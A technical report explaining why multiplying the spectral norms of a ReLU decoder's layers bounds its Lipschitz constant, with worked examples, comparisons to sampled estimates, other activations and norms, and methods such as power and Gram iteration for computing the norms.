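# Lipschitz bounds for ReLU decoders from products of layer spectral norms

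## What is a decoder, and what does its Lipschitz constant measure?

A decoder is a neural network that turns a short list of numbers, the latent vector, into a larger output such as an image. The latent vector often has between 10 and 500 entries, while even a small greyscale picture of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels. A decoder's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which the decoder can magnify a change in the latent vector. If the constant is 5, moving the latent vector by a distance of 0.1 in any direction, from any starting point, moves the image by at most 0.5.

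Distance here means Euclidean distance, which is the length of the difference between two vectors. The length, or Euclidean norm, of a vector $v$ is $\|v\| = \sqrt{v_1^2 + \dots + v_n^2}$. If pixel values range from 0 (black) to 1 (white), two images at distance 0.5 could differ by half the range in a single pixel, or by about 0.018 in each of the 784 pixels, which few people would notice.

### Two common decoders

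Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced the variational autoencoder (VAE), which trains a decoder together with a second network, the encoder. The encoder reads an image $x$ and outputs two vectors, a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. The latent vector is then a random draw,

$$z = \mu + \sigma \odot \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is standard Gaussian noise and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The decoder maps $z$ back to an image. Strictly, its output describes a probability distribution over images, often a Gaussian, and the function $g(z)$ whose sensitivity matters here is the mean of that distribution.

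VAE training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the encoder when its distribution over $z$ differs from a fixed prior, usually the standard Gaussian (mean 0 and variance 1 in every entry). *Generative Models* (2026) explains that this penalty makes a latent vector drawn from the prior decode into realistic data. After training, the decoder alone can generate new images.

The prior also sets the scale of the latent space, which is needed to interpret a Lipschitz constant. If we divided every latent vector by ten and adjusted the decoder to produce the same images, its Lipschitz constant would be ten times as large. Under a standard Gaussian prior on latent vectors with 100 entries, a typical vector has length about 10 and two independent draws are about 14 apart, so a perturbation of length 0.1 is small.

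The generator of a generative adversarial network (GAN) is also a decoder. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow et al., 2014) trains a generator $G$, which maps random noise $z$ to an image, against a discriminator $D$, which outputs the probability that an image came from the real data. $D$ learns to distinguish real images from generated ones, and $G$ learns to produce images that $D$ misclassifies as real. There is no encoder, so real images are not assigned latent vectors. Much of the GAN literature on Lipschitz constants concerns the discriminator, because one popular variant, the Wasserstein GAN, needs a discriminator with a bounded constant. This report instead concerns the generator's constant.

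### ReLU networks and their Jacobians

A feedforward network applies its layers in sequence. Write $h_0 = z$ for the latent vector. Each hidden layer $k$ multiplies the previous result by a weight matrix $W_k$, adds a bias vector $b_k$, and applies an activation function to every entry:

$$h_k = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_k h_{k-1} + b_k), \qquad k = 1, \dots, K-1.$$

The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is the function $\max(0, t)$, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The last layer usually omits it, giving $g(z) = W_K h_{K-1} + b_K$. Many image decoders add a final squashing function to keep pixel values in range. Goodfellow and colleagues' generators, for instance, mixed ReLUs with sigmoids. A sigmoid never magnifies the difference between two inputs. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) gives its Lipschitz constant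 as 1/4, correcting earlier papers that used 1.

At any input, each ReLU is either on (its input is positive) or off. The activation pattern records these states, and *The Geometry of ReLU Networks through the ReLU Transition Graph* (2025) writes it as a string of zeros and ones with one digit per unit. The latent vectors that share a pattern form a convex polyhedron, within which the network multiplies its input by a fixed matrix and adds a constant vector. A ReLU decoder is therefore made of flat pieces, though neighbouring patterns can belong to the same piece. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) points out that when a whole layer is off, many patterns give the same linear function.

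Two more definitions make it possible to measure how steep each piece is. The spectral norm of a matrix, $\|W\|_2$, is its largest singular value, which is the most it can stretch any vector. Take

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The 2×2 matrix with diagonal entries 3 and 0.5 triples the horizontal part of a vector and halves the vertical part, so it turns a circle of radius 1 into an ellipse that reaches 3 units sideways and half a unit upwards. Its singular values are 3 and 0.5, and its spectral norm is the larger of these, 3. A vector of length 1 at 45 degrees comes out with length about 2.15, because only horizontal vectors are stretched by the full factor of 3.

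The Jacobian $J(z)$ is the matrix of partial derivatives of the outputs with respect to the latent entries at the point $z$. For a small latent perturbation $\delta$, the output changes by about $J(z)\delta$, so the spectral norm of $J(z)$ is the worst magnification at that point. In a ReLU network the approximation is exact as long as $z$ and $z+\delta$ lie in the same region. *MIQCQP reformulation of the ReLU neural networks Lipschitz constant estimation problem* (2024) gives the formula:

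$$J = W_K D_{K-1} W_{K-1} \cdots D_1 W_1,$$

where $D_k$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit of layer $k$ that is on and a 0 for each that is off. The biases do not appear, although they help decide which units are on.

On the border between regions, the input to some ReLU is exactly zero, where the ReLU has a corner and no derivative. Software has to pick a value for the derivative there, and its choice can produce a wrong slope. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, write the identity function as $2x - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. Its slope is 1 everywhere, but the machine-learning library PyTorch takes the ReLU's derivative at zero to be 0 and so returns a slope of 2 at $x = 0$. Jordan and Dimakis replace the missing derivative with a "generalized Jacobian", a set of matrices built from the Jacobians at nearby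 points, and prove that for almost every choice of weights, automatic differentiation always returns a member of that set.

### The constant, and the numbers people confuse with it

Formally, the Lipschitz constant of a decoder is

$$L(g) = \sup_{z \neq z'} \frac{\|g(z) - g(z')\|}{\|z - z'\|},$$

the largest ratio of output distance to latent distance over all pairs of latent vectors. (The supremum, sup, is the smallest number that no ratio exceeds.) Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, recall a theorem of Rademacher's that turns this search over pairs into a search over points: $L(g)$ equals the largest spectral norm the Jacobian reaches anywhere. For ReLU networks the reason is easy to see. Walk in a straight line from $z$ to $z'$. Inside each region the output moves by at most the Jacobian's spectral norm times the distance walked, so the whole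 trip cannot beat the steepest region. And a short step inside the steepest region, in its most sensitive direction, achieves that ratio exactly.

A decoder with one latent number and one output pixel is small enough to check by hand:

$$g(z) = 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z - 1).$$

Below $z = 0$ both units are off and the slope is 0. Between 0 and 1 only the left-hand unit is on and the slope is 3. Above 1 both are on and the slope is 1. The true Lipschitz constant is 3.

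A Lipschitz bound is a number that the true constant provably cannot exceed. Multiplying the spectral norms of this decoder's two weight matrices gives a bound of $\sqrt{2} \times \sqrt{13} \approx 5.1$, which is valid but larger than the true constant. Such loose bounds are useful because the true constant is hard to compute. Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing it exactly is NP-hard even for ReLU networks with two layers, so no known method computes it efficiently for every network.

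An estimate from sampled points errs in the other direction. Computing the slope at $z = -1$, $z = 2$ and $z = 3$ gives an estimate of 1, because all three points miss the steep stretch. The largest Jacobian norm in a sample can only be too low (setting aside the software's trouble at corners, which a random sample hits with probability zero), so it guarantees nothing about unsampled points. Some methods extrapolate beyond the sample. CLEVER, which Luo and colleagues describe, fits an extreme-value distribution to sampled gradient norms and uses the distribution's upper end as its estimate. This estimate may be above or below the true value, so it is neither an upper bound nor a lower bound.

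An experiment in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (Khromov and Singh, 2023) shows how far apart these numbers are in a small ReLU classifier trained on points in a two-dimensional square. The largest Jacobian norm was 135.8 at the training points and rose only to 144.2 with a sample of a million points across the square. The product of spectral norms was 389.1. A million points cover a two-dimensional square well, so the constant over that square is probably close to 144. In a 100-dimensional latent space, a sample of the same size would leave nearly everything unexplored and would not justify the same confidence.

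A local Lipschitz constant is the same ratio taken only over latent vectors in a stated region, such as a ball around one $z$. In the toy decoder it is 1 over all $z$ greater than 1. It never exceeds the global constant and may be far smaller, but it applies only to pairs of latent vectors within the region. Like the global constant, it is an exact quantity that can be bounded from above or estimated by sampling. A number reported as "the local Lipschitz constant" of a large network may be either a proven bound or a sampled estimate, so it is worth checking which.

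### What moves a latent vector

The most direct threat is an attacker who can change the latent vector. This can happen in semantic communication, where a sender's encoder compresses an image to a latent vector, which is sent by radio to a receiver's decoder that rebuilds the image. *Unanticipated Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Communication* (2026) models an adversary who knows both networks, observes the received signal and adds a perturbation tailored to it. The paper measures robustness as the least attack power that causes a given distortion. A Lipschitz constant controls a similar quantity, since moving the output of a decoder with constant $L$ by a distance $D$ requires a perturbation of length at least $D/L$.

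In *AI-Native Task-Oriented Semantic Communications over a Relay* (2026), a malicious relay station used such an attack on the latent signals passing through it and cut semantic accuracy by up to 89%. Semantic accuracy measures whether the message's meaning survives. Some attackers don't keep the change small. *Rethinking Security in Semantic Communication* (2025) describes one who replaces the latent vector with another that decodes to a picture of the attacker's choosing. The replacement has to look statistically like a legitimate code, but it can be far from the original, and a Lipschitz constant offers little protection over long distances.

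Latent vectors also change without an attack, because radio channels add noise to them and compression rounds them. Rounding to the nearest integer moves each scaled latent entry by at most 1/2. *PerQ* (2026), a method for neural image compression, uses this fact and the decoder's local Lipschitz constants to bound how much the image can change. With a rounding step of $q$ and $d$ latent entries, the whole vector moves by at most $q\sqrt{d}/2$, which is 0.5 when $q = 0.1$ and $d = 100$.

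An attacker may instead have access only to the encoder's input. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) includes such an attack, which alters an image slightly to move its latent vector as far as possible. That distance depends on the encoder, and the decoder's Lipschitz constant does not bound it.

### Why the worst case

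An average sensitivity would be easier to estimate than a Lipschitz constant, and it may be more useful when the errors come from rounding or channel noise. *Training-Free Vector Quantization via Gaussian VAEs* (2025), for example, notes that the decoder's Lipschitz constant could in theory magnify the rounding error, but reports that the actual loss of quality stays reasonable.

An attacker, however, can choose the perturbation instead of drawing it at random. Suppose a decoder with 100 latent entries is sensitive in only one direction, with a Jacobian whose largest singular value is 50 and whose others are zero. A random perturbation of length 1 lies mostly in other directions and moves the output by about 5 (the root-mean-square value, $50/\sqrt{100}$). An attacker who knows the sensitive direction can move it by 50. The ratio of the worst case to the average grows with the square root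 of the number of latent entries, so the average becomes a worse guide as the latent space gets bigger. Averaging over starting points also hides the worst case. Khromov and Singh track both the average and the maximum Jacobian norm, and warn that the average can be too far below the maximum to support claims about the Lipschitz constant.

The classic evidence comes from image classifiers in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013). Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 made handwritten digits, whose pixels ran from 0 to 1, hardly readable, yet 51% of the classifications were still right. Optimised perturbations with a standard deviation of only 0.06 reduced a linear classifier's accuracy to 0%. The paper describes adversarial examples as "pockets" that random sampling around an image rarely finds.

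The paper by Szegedy and colleagues that made adversarial examples widely known also introduced the product bound for neural networks. They bounded each layer by its operator norm (the spectral norm, for a weight matrix) and multiplied the results. To Scaman and Virmaux's knowledge, this was the first upper bound on a neural network's Lipschitz constant. Szegedy and colleagues noted that a large bound does not show that adversarial examples exist, but a small enough one rules them out.

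## Why does multiplying the layers' spectral norms give a bound?

Each weight matrix in a ReLU decoder multiplies the distance between two vectors by at most its spectral norm, and the ReLUs cannot increase that distance. The product of the spectral norms is therefore an upper bound on the decoder's Lipschitz constant. One proof follows a pair of vectors through the layers, and another multiplies out the Jacobian. The Jacobian proof takes more work, but it shows where the bound becomes loose.

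### Following two vectors through the layers

Start with a single ReLU and two inputs, $a$ and $b$. The claim is that

$$|\max(0,a) - \max(0,b)| \le |a - b|.$$

If inputs $a$ and $b$ are both positive, the ReLU changes neither, so the outputs are as far apart as the inputs. If neither is positive, both outputs are zero, so the distance between them is zero. If only $a$ is positive, the outputs are $a$ apart and the inputs are $a + |b|$ apart, which is at least as large. The same holds with $a$ and $b$ swapped. *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks* (Avant and Morgansen, 2021) tabulates the ratio of output distance to input distance in each case. When one input is positive and the other negative, the ratio is strictly between 0 and 1. For example, inputs of 1 and −4 are 5 apart and their outputs are 1 apart, a ratio of 1/5.

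A function that never increases a distance is 1-Lipschitz. To extend the property from numbers to vectors, apply the inequality to each coordinate, square it and add up:

$$\|\mathrm{ReLU}(u) - \mathrm{ReLU}(v)\|^2 = \sum_i \big(\mathrm{ReLU}(u_i) - \mathrm{ReLU}(v_i)\big)^2 \le \sum_i (u_i - v_i)^2 = \|u - v\|^2.$$

Next comes the affine part of a layer, which sends $u$ to $Wu + b$. For two inputs $u$ and $v$ the bias cancels:

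$$\|(Wu + b) - (Wv + b)\| = \|W(u - v)\| \le \|W\|_2\,\|u - v\|.$$

The two sides are equal when $u - v$ points in the direction that $W$ stretches most, so the spectral norm is the exact Lipschitz constant of an affine layer. Luo and colleagues state that the same holds for convolutional layers, because a convolution is multiplication by a very large matrix with many repeated entries.

Once a ReLU follows the affine layer, the spectral norm is in general only an upper bound on the layer's Lipschitz constant, although the summary table in Avant and Morgansen lists it as exact. For example, a layer with one input, two units with weights 1 and −1, and no biases has a matrix with spectral norm $\sqrt{2}$. But a positive input turns on only the first unit and a negative input only the second, so the layer's Lipschitz constant is 1.

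The last step is to chain the layers together. If a function $f$ has Lipschitz constant $L_f$ and a function $h$ has constant $L_h$, then applying $f$ and then $h$ gives

$$\|h(f(u)) - h(f(v))\| \le L_h\,\|f(u) - f(v)\| \le L_h L_f\,\|u - v\|.$$

Avant and Morgansen prove the same rule for local constants. In their version, the constant of $h$ must hold on the set of all vectors that $f$ can produce from the chosen region.

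Now let $h_k$ be the output of hidden layer $k$ for the latent vector $z$, and $h_k'$ its output for $z + \delta$. The first layer gives $\|h_1' - h_1\| \le \|W_1\|_2\|\delta\|$. The second gives

$$\|h_2' - h_2\| \le \|W_2\|_2\,\|h_1' - h_1\| \le \|W_2\|_2\,\|W_1\|_2\,\|\delta\|,$$

and each further layer adds a factor. After $K$ layers,

$$\|g(z+\delta) - g(z)\| \le \Big(\prod_{k=1}^{K} \|W_k\|_2\Big)\,\|\delta\|.$$

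The number in brackets is the product bound. It holds for every starting point $z$ and every perturbation $\delta$, and it doesn't depend on the biases.

Lipschitz bounds multiply when layers are applied in sequence. If a decoder adds the outputs of two parallel branches, their bounds add instead, by the triangle inequality. Luo and colleagues apply this to residual blocks, which compute $x + \phi(x)$ and so have a Lipschitz constant of at most $1 + L_\phi$, where $L_\phi$ is the constant of $\phi$.

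### A running example

A decoder with two latent entries, two hidden units and two outputs will serve as a running example:

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad b_1 = \begin{pmatrix} -4 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \quad b_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Written out, it computes

$$g(z) = \big(\mathrm{ReLU}(3z_1 - 4),\; 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z_2)\big).$$

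The spectral norm of a diagonal matrix is the largest absolute value among its entries, so the two norms are 3 and 2 and the product bound is 6. Moving the latent vector by 0.1 from any starting point therefore changes the output by at most 0.6.

Moving from $z = (2, 1)$ to $(2.1, 1)$, for instance, takes the hidden vector from $(2, 1)$ to $(2.3, 1)$ and the output from $(2, 2)$ to $(2.3, 2)$. The output moves by 0.3, while the bound allows 0.6. No input move of this length changes the output by more than 0.3, since the decoder's true Lipschitz constant is 3. The bias of −4 keeps the first hidden unit at zero until $z_1$ exceeds 4/3, but the bound is 6 whatever the biases are.

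A looser bound can be computed without singular values, because the spectral norm of an $m \times n$ matrix is at most $\sqrt{mn}$ times its largest absolute entry. In the running example, this replaces the norms 3 and 2 with 6 and 4, so the bound rises from 6 to 24. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2019) use this looser bound in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* to show that, for a fixed largest weight, the bound grows exponentially with depth and polynomially with width.

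### The same bound from the Jacobian

The second proof starts from the formula for the Jacobian,

$$J(z) = W_K D_{K-1} W_{K-1} \cdots D_1 W_1,$$

where the diagonal matrices $D_k$ hold the activation pattern as ones and zeros. A product of matrices stretches a vector by at most the product of their spectral norms. Multiplying by $D_k$ keeps some entries of a vector and sets the others to zero, which cannot lengthen it, so $D_k$ has spectral norm 1 (or 0, if the whole layer is off). Hence

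$$\|J(z)\|_2 \le \|W_K\|_2\,\|W_{K-1}\|_2 \cdots \|W_1\|_2.$$

In the running example, the Jacobian is diagonal with entries $3d_1$ and $2d_2$, where $d_i$ is 1 if hidden unit $i$ is on and 0 if it is off.

So far this bounds only the slope at a point, but a latent perturbation is a finite move that may cross many regions with different Jacobians. The straight-line walk described earlier extends the bound to finite moves because it consists of finitely many pieces. A decoder with $N$ hidden units has at most $2^N$ activation patterns, and each pattern's region is convex, so a straight line that leaves a region never returns to it.

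Avant and Morgansen then add up the pieces. Let the straight path from $z$ to $z + \delta$ change region at the fractions $0 = \alpha_0 < \alpha_1 < \dots < \alpha_p = 1$ of its length, and let $J_i$ be the Jacobian on piece $i$. On that piece the decoder is affine, so its output moves by exactly $(\alpha_i - \alpha_{i-1})J_i\delta$. The decoder is continuous, so its output doesn't jump between pieces, and the total is

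$$g(z + \delta) - g(z) = \sum_{i=1}^{p} (\alpha_i - \alpha_{i-1})\,J_i\,\delta.$$

By the triangle inequality, the length of this sum is at most $\sum_i (\alpha_i - \alpha_{i-1})\|J_i\|_2\|\delta\|$. The fractions $\alpha_i - \alpha_{i-1}$ add up to 1, so this is $\|\delta\|$ times a weighted average of the Jacobian norms along the path. Each of those norms is at most the product of the layers' spectral norms, so their average is too, which gives the product bound again.

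In the running example, take the path from $(1, 1)$ to $(2, 1)$. The first hidden unit turns on when $z_1$ reaches 4/3, a third of the way along. For the first third, the Jacobian is $\mathrm{diag}(0, 2)$ and the output doesn't change. For the other two thirds, it is $\mathrm{diag}(3, 2)$ and the first output rises by $\tfrac{2}{3} \times 3 = 2$. This matches the outputs computed directly at the two endpoints, $(0, 2)$ and $(2, 2)$.

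A path can run along the border between two regions, as it does here if $z_1$ stays at exactly 4/3 while $z_2$ changes. The input to the first ReLU is then zero throughout, and *LipBaB* (2021), a method for computing exact Lipschitz constants, notes that the Jacobian is undefined at such points. The proof still holds because a continuous function agrees on the border with the affine formulas of the regions on either side, so the proof can use either region's matrix. *MIQCQP reformulation of the ReLU neural networks Lipschitz constant estimation problem* treats the same case with a generalized Jacobian. A unit whose input is exactly zero may then have any entry from 0 to 1 in its matrix $D_k$, but only 0 and 1 need to be checked to find the largest norm.

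### What the bound discards

The Jacobian proof passes through an intermediate quantity that the layer-by-layer proof skips:

$$L(g) = \max_{D \text{ that occur}} \|W_K D_{K-1} \cdots D_1 W_1\|_2 \;\le\; \max_{\text{all } D} \|W_K D_{K-1} \cdots D_1 W_1\|_2 \;\le\; \prod_{k=1}^{K} \|W_k\|_2.$$

The maximum on the left runs only over activation patterns that some latent vector produces. The middle one runs over every way of filling the diagonals with zeros and ones, including patterns that never occur. Scaman and Virmaux take this step because the true diagonals are hard to work with, since each depends on the latent vector and on all the layers before it. The product on the right ignores the diagonals and allows every layer to stretch its input by the full spectral norm, whether or not the previous layer can output a vector in the direction that layer stretches most.

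A decoder with one latent number and one output can lose something at both steps:

$$g(z) = \mathrm{ReLU}(z) - 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z - 1).$$

Its slope is 0 below $z = 0$, 1 between $z = 0$ and $z = 1$, and −2 above $z = 1$, so its true Lipschitz constant is 2. The four on/off patterns of the two units give slopes of 0, 1, −2 and −3. The slope of −3 can't occur, because the second unit is on only when $z$ is above 1 and the first is off only when $z$ is not above 0. A maximum over all four patterns still includes that slope, so it gives a bound of 3. The product of the spectral norms gives a bound of $\sqrt{2} \times \sqrt{10} \approx 4.5$.

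### ReLU is more than 1-Lipschitz

Both proofs use a single fact about the ReLU, that it never increases a distance. The absolute value function has that property too, but a ReLU also never reverses direction. If $a > b$, then $\mathrm{ReLU}(a) \ge \mathrm{ReLU}(b)$, and so

$$0 \le \frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(a) - \mathrm{ReLU}(b)}{a - b} \le 1.$$

Syed and Hu (2025), in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, call this the [0,1] slope restriction. They note that sigmoid and tanh also satisfy it, and that the product bound does not need the restriction, since the bound holds for any 1-Lipschitz activation.

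How much this can cost is easy to see in a small case. Compare two functions with the same weights and biases,

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z + 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \qquad \text{and} \qquad |z + 1| - |z|.$$

In both functions, each of the two layers has spectral norm $\sqrt{2}$, so the product bound is 2. The second function attains this bound. As $z$ goes from −1 to 0, the first absolute value rises while the second falls, so their difference rises from −1 to 1, a slope of 2. In the ReLU version, neither term decreases as $z$ rises, so subtracting the second term cannot increase the slope, which never exceeds 1. A method that uses only the weights and the fact that the activation is 1-Lipschitz must give both functions the same bound, so it can never prove a bound below 2 for the ReLU version.

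The Jacobian proof loses information about the diagonal entries of $D_k$ at the step $\|D_k\|_2 \le 1$. These entries are 1 and 0 in a ReLU network and 1 and −1 in an absolute value network, and both kinds of matrix satisfy the bound.

*Lipschitz Certificates for Layered Network Structures Driven by Averaged Activation Operators* (2019) expresses the stronger property in another way. An averaged operator is a weighted mixture of the identity, which leaves its input alone, and some 1-Lipschitz map. The ReLU is an even mixture of the identity and the absolute value:

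$$\mathrm{ReLU}(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,t + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|t|.$$

Even mixtures of this kind are "firmly nonexpansive". For the ReLU this means that

$$\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(a) - \mathrm{ReLU}(b)\big)^2 \le (a - b)\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(a) - \mathrm{ReLU}(b)\big),$$

which rules out a slope of −1, as the 1-Lipschitz inequality does not. Several tighter bounds, including those from semidefinite programming, rely on this slope restriction.

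### Other activations

For activations other than the ReLU, the layer-by-layer proof still works if each activation contributes its own Lipschitz constant as an extra factor. That constant is the steepest slope of the activation's graph. Luo and colleagues give these values:

| Activation | Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|
| ReLU | 1 |
| Leaky ReLU, $\max(\alpha t, t)$ | $\max(1, \alpha)$, usually 1 |
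| Tanh | 1 |
| Softplus, $\log(1 + e^t)$ | 1 |
| Sigmoid, $1/(1 + e^{-t})$ | 1/4 |
| Swish | about 1.1 |
| GELU | about 1.13 |

A leaky ReLU multiplies negative inputs by a small number $\alpha$ instead of replacing them with zero. Since $\alpha$ is typically below 1, the graph is still steepest for positive inputs. Tanh has slope $1 - \tanh^2(t)$, which peaks at 1 when $t = 0$. A sigmoid with output $s$ has slope $s(1 - s)$, which peaks at 1/4 when $s = 1/2$.

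Sigmoids therefore lower the bound. Applying a sigmoid to each output of the running example would reduce it from 6 to 1.5. A bound computed with the older value of 1 for the sigmoid's Lipschitz constant is still valid, but each layer of sigmoids makes it larger than necessary by another factor of four.

Swish and GELU are smooth relatives of the ReLU, but their slopes slightly exceed 1 for some inputs. The plain product of spectral norms may therefore be too small, and it is no longer a proven bound. With ten layers of GELUs, the product has to be multiplied by a correction factor of $1.13^{10}$, or about 3.4.

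### The version for the maximum norm

Euclidean distance adds up changes across the whole image. Sometimes the more useful question is how far any single pixel can move. The maximum norm, $\|v\|_\infty = \max_i |v_i|$, measures a vector by its largest entry. The proof carries over almost unchanged, because, as *MaxGain* (2018) notes, common activations have constant 1 in this norm as well. Only the matrix norm is different. Entry $i$ of $W\delta$ is $\sum_j W_{ij}\delta_j$, and if no entry of $\delta$ exceeds $\varepsilon$ in size, this sum is at most $\varepsilon\sum_j |W_{ij}|$. Choosing each $\delta_j$ to be $\varepsilon$ with the same sign as $W_{ij}$ reaches that value. The norm of $W$ is therefore its largest absolute row sum, and for a ReLU decoder

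$$\|g(z + \delta) - g(z)\|_\infty \le \Big(\prod_{k=1}^{K} \max_i \sum_j |W_{k,ij}|\Big)\,\|\delta\|_\infty,$$

where $W_{k,ij}$ is the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ of $W_k$.

This version suits rounding errors, which have a known maximum size in each latent entry. In the running example, the largest row sums are 3 and 2, so the bound is again 6. Rounding the latent vector with a step of 0.1 moves each entry by at most 0.05, so each output changes by at most 0.3. The Euclidean bound is weaker here because the whole latent vector can move by up to $0.05\sqrt{2} \approx 0.071$, which allows a single output to change by about 0.42.

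When a decoder has one latent number and one output, the Euclidean and maximum norms are equal on both its input and its output, so the product of spectral norms and the product of maximum absolute row sums bound the same Lipschitz constant. For the decoder $3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z - 1)$, whose true constant is 3, the row sums give $1 \times 5 = 5$, slightly tighter than the 5.1 from spectral norms.

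Large dense layers can reverse the comparison. Take a 100 × 100 matrix whose entries are all 0.1 or −0.1 and whose rows are at right angles to each other. It preserves the length of every vector, so its spectral norm is 1, but the absolute values in each row sum to 10. For two such layers, the row-sum bound is 100, while the product of the spectral norms is 1. Switching to Euclidean distance multiplies the spectral bound by $\sqrt{100} = 10$, because a vector with 100 entries can be ten times as long as its largest entry. No output therefore moves by more than 10 times the largest latent change. Each further layer of this kind would multiply the row-sum bound by 10 and leave the spectral bound unchanged.

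## How is the product computed for a real decoder?

The product bound multiplies one number per layer, which for layers with weights is the spectral norm. For a dense layer of moderate size, a singular value decomposition (SVD) from a standard library gives the norm directly. Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues timed this at about 1.5 seconds for a 2000 × 1000 matrix in *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (2023). Convolutional layers correspond to much larger matrices. A layer that maps a 64 × 64 image with 64 channels to another of the same size has a matrix with about 69 billion entries, too many to decompose or even to store comfortably. For such layers, the norm has to be computed with an iterative method.

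### Power iteration

Power iteration finds the direction that a matrix $W$ stretches most by applying the matrix over and over. Start with a random vector $v$ of length 1 and repeat two steps:

1. Compute $W^\top W v$.
2. Divide the result by its length and call it $v$ again.

After the last repetition, the estimate of the spectral norm is $\|Wv\|$. This works because $v$ is a sum of parts along the perpendicular singular directions of $W$, and each repetition multiplies the part for singular value $\sigma_i$ by $\sigma_i^2$. The part with the largest singular value therefore grows fastest and eventually dominates.

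Scaman and Virmaux showed how to do this without ever writing down $W$. Let $f$ be the affine part of a layer, before its activation, and define

$$s(v) = \tfrac{1}{2}\|f(v) - f(0)\|^2.$$

Subtracting $f(0)$ removes the bias, so $s(v) = \tfrac12\|Wv\|^2$. Its gradient is $W^\top W v$, which any deep-learning library can compute by automatic differentiation. The program runs the layer, computes the gradient, rescales it, and finishes by computing $\|f(v) - f(0)\|$. The same few lines of code work for dense layers and for convolutions with any stride or padding.

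The estimate approaches the spectral norm from below, because $W$ stretches no vector by more than its spectral norm. A product of unconverged estimates is therefore not a proven bound.

For the matrix $W = \mathrm{diag}(3, 2.9)$ and a starting vector with equal weight on both coordinates, the estimated spectral norm before any power iterations is $\sqrt{(9 + 8.41)/2} \approx 2.950$, less than 2% below the true value of 3. For ten such layers, the product of the estimates is about 50,000, while the product of the true norms is 59,049, so the claimed bound is about 15% too low. Ten iterations per layer raise each estimate only to 2.980, because the two singular values are nearly equal and the component along the second direction shrinks slowly relative to the first. A starting vector of $(0, 1)$ would give 2.9 after any number of iterations, since it has no component along the first direction.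 A random start almost surely avoids this, but it can still be close enough to $(0, 1)$ to delay convergence.

Delattre and colleagues measured the error of power iteration on 100 random matrices of size 2000 × 1000. Its estimate of the spectral norm was on average 3.3% too low after 10 repetitions, 0.14% after 100 and 0.0002% after 1,000. If each layer's estimate were 3.3% too low, a ten-layer product would be 28% too low.

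Coding mistakes can do far more damage. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found a bug in the rescaling step of an existing certifier's power iteration. To exploit it, they trained an ordinary digit classifier, then repeatedly halved the weights of one layer and doubled those of the next. This left the product bound essentially unchanged, but the certifier computed tiny constants. It reported that 98.42% of 10,000 test images were classified correctly and safe against any perturbation of length up to 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found successful attacks of that size on 8,682 of the certified images.

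### Estimates that are never too low

The simplest safe estimate of the spectral norm is the Frobenius norm, $\|W\|_F$, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. It equals the square root of the sum of all squared singular values, so it can't be smaller than the largest singular value, which is the spectral norm. For $\mathrm{diag}(3, 2.9)$ it gives 4.17, while the spectral norm is 3. Over ten layers with this matrix, the resulting bound is 27 times the product of the spectral norms.

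Another estimate uses only sums of absolute entries:

$$\|W\|_2 \le \sqrt{(\text{largest column sum}) \times (\text{largest row sum})}.$$

For $\mathrm{diag}(3, 2.9)$ this gives exactly 3. The estimate is poor when a matrix has many entries of mixed sign. Both methods give 10 for the earlier 100 × 100 matrix of entries ±0.1, whose spectral norm is 1. Both take little computation, so one can run both and keep the smaller estimate.

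Gram iteration, which Delattre and colleagues introduced in their 2023 paper, keeps the safety of the Frobenius norm and removes nearly all of its slack. Set $W^{(1)} = W$ and repeat

$$W^{(t+1)} = \big(W^{(t)}\big)^\top W^{(t)}.$$

Each step squares every singular value. The bound after $t-1$ steps is the Frobenius norm of the current matrix with the squaring undone:

$$\|W\|_2 \;\le\; \big\|W^{(t)}\big\|_F^{\,2^{1-t}} = \Big(\sum_i \sigma_i^{2^t}\Big)^{2^{-t}}.$$

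The largest singular value is one of the terms in the sum, so the right-hand side can't fall below it, however early the iteration stops. As the exponent doubles, the largest term swamps the rest and the bound closes in quickly. For $\mathrm{diag}(3, 2.9)$, the two methods compare as follows:

| Steps | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.950 | 4.172 |
| 1 | 2.954 | 3.510 |
| 2 | 2.957 | 3.220 |
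| 4 | 2.964 | 3.027 |
| 6 | 2.970 | 3.0003 |

On the 2000 × 1000 matrices, ten Gram steps overestimated the spectral norm by 0.0007% and took less than a fifth of the time of 100 power iterations. But Gram iteration needs the matrix itself or a compact description of it, while power iteration only needs to run the layer.

Delattre, Barthélemy and Allauzen (2024), in *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings*, prove that any matrix norm satisfying $\|AB\| \le \|A\|\,\|B\|$ can replace the Frobenius norm. The largest row sum is such a norm. After one Gram step, it gives the square root of the largest row sum of $W^\top W$, which is never worse than the column-and-row estimate above.

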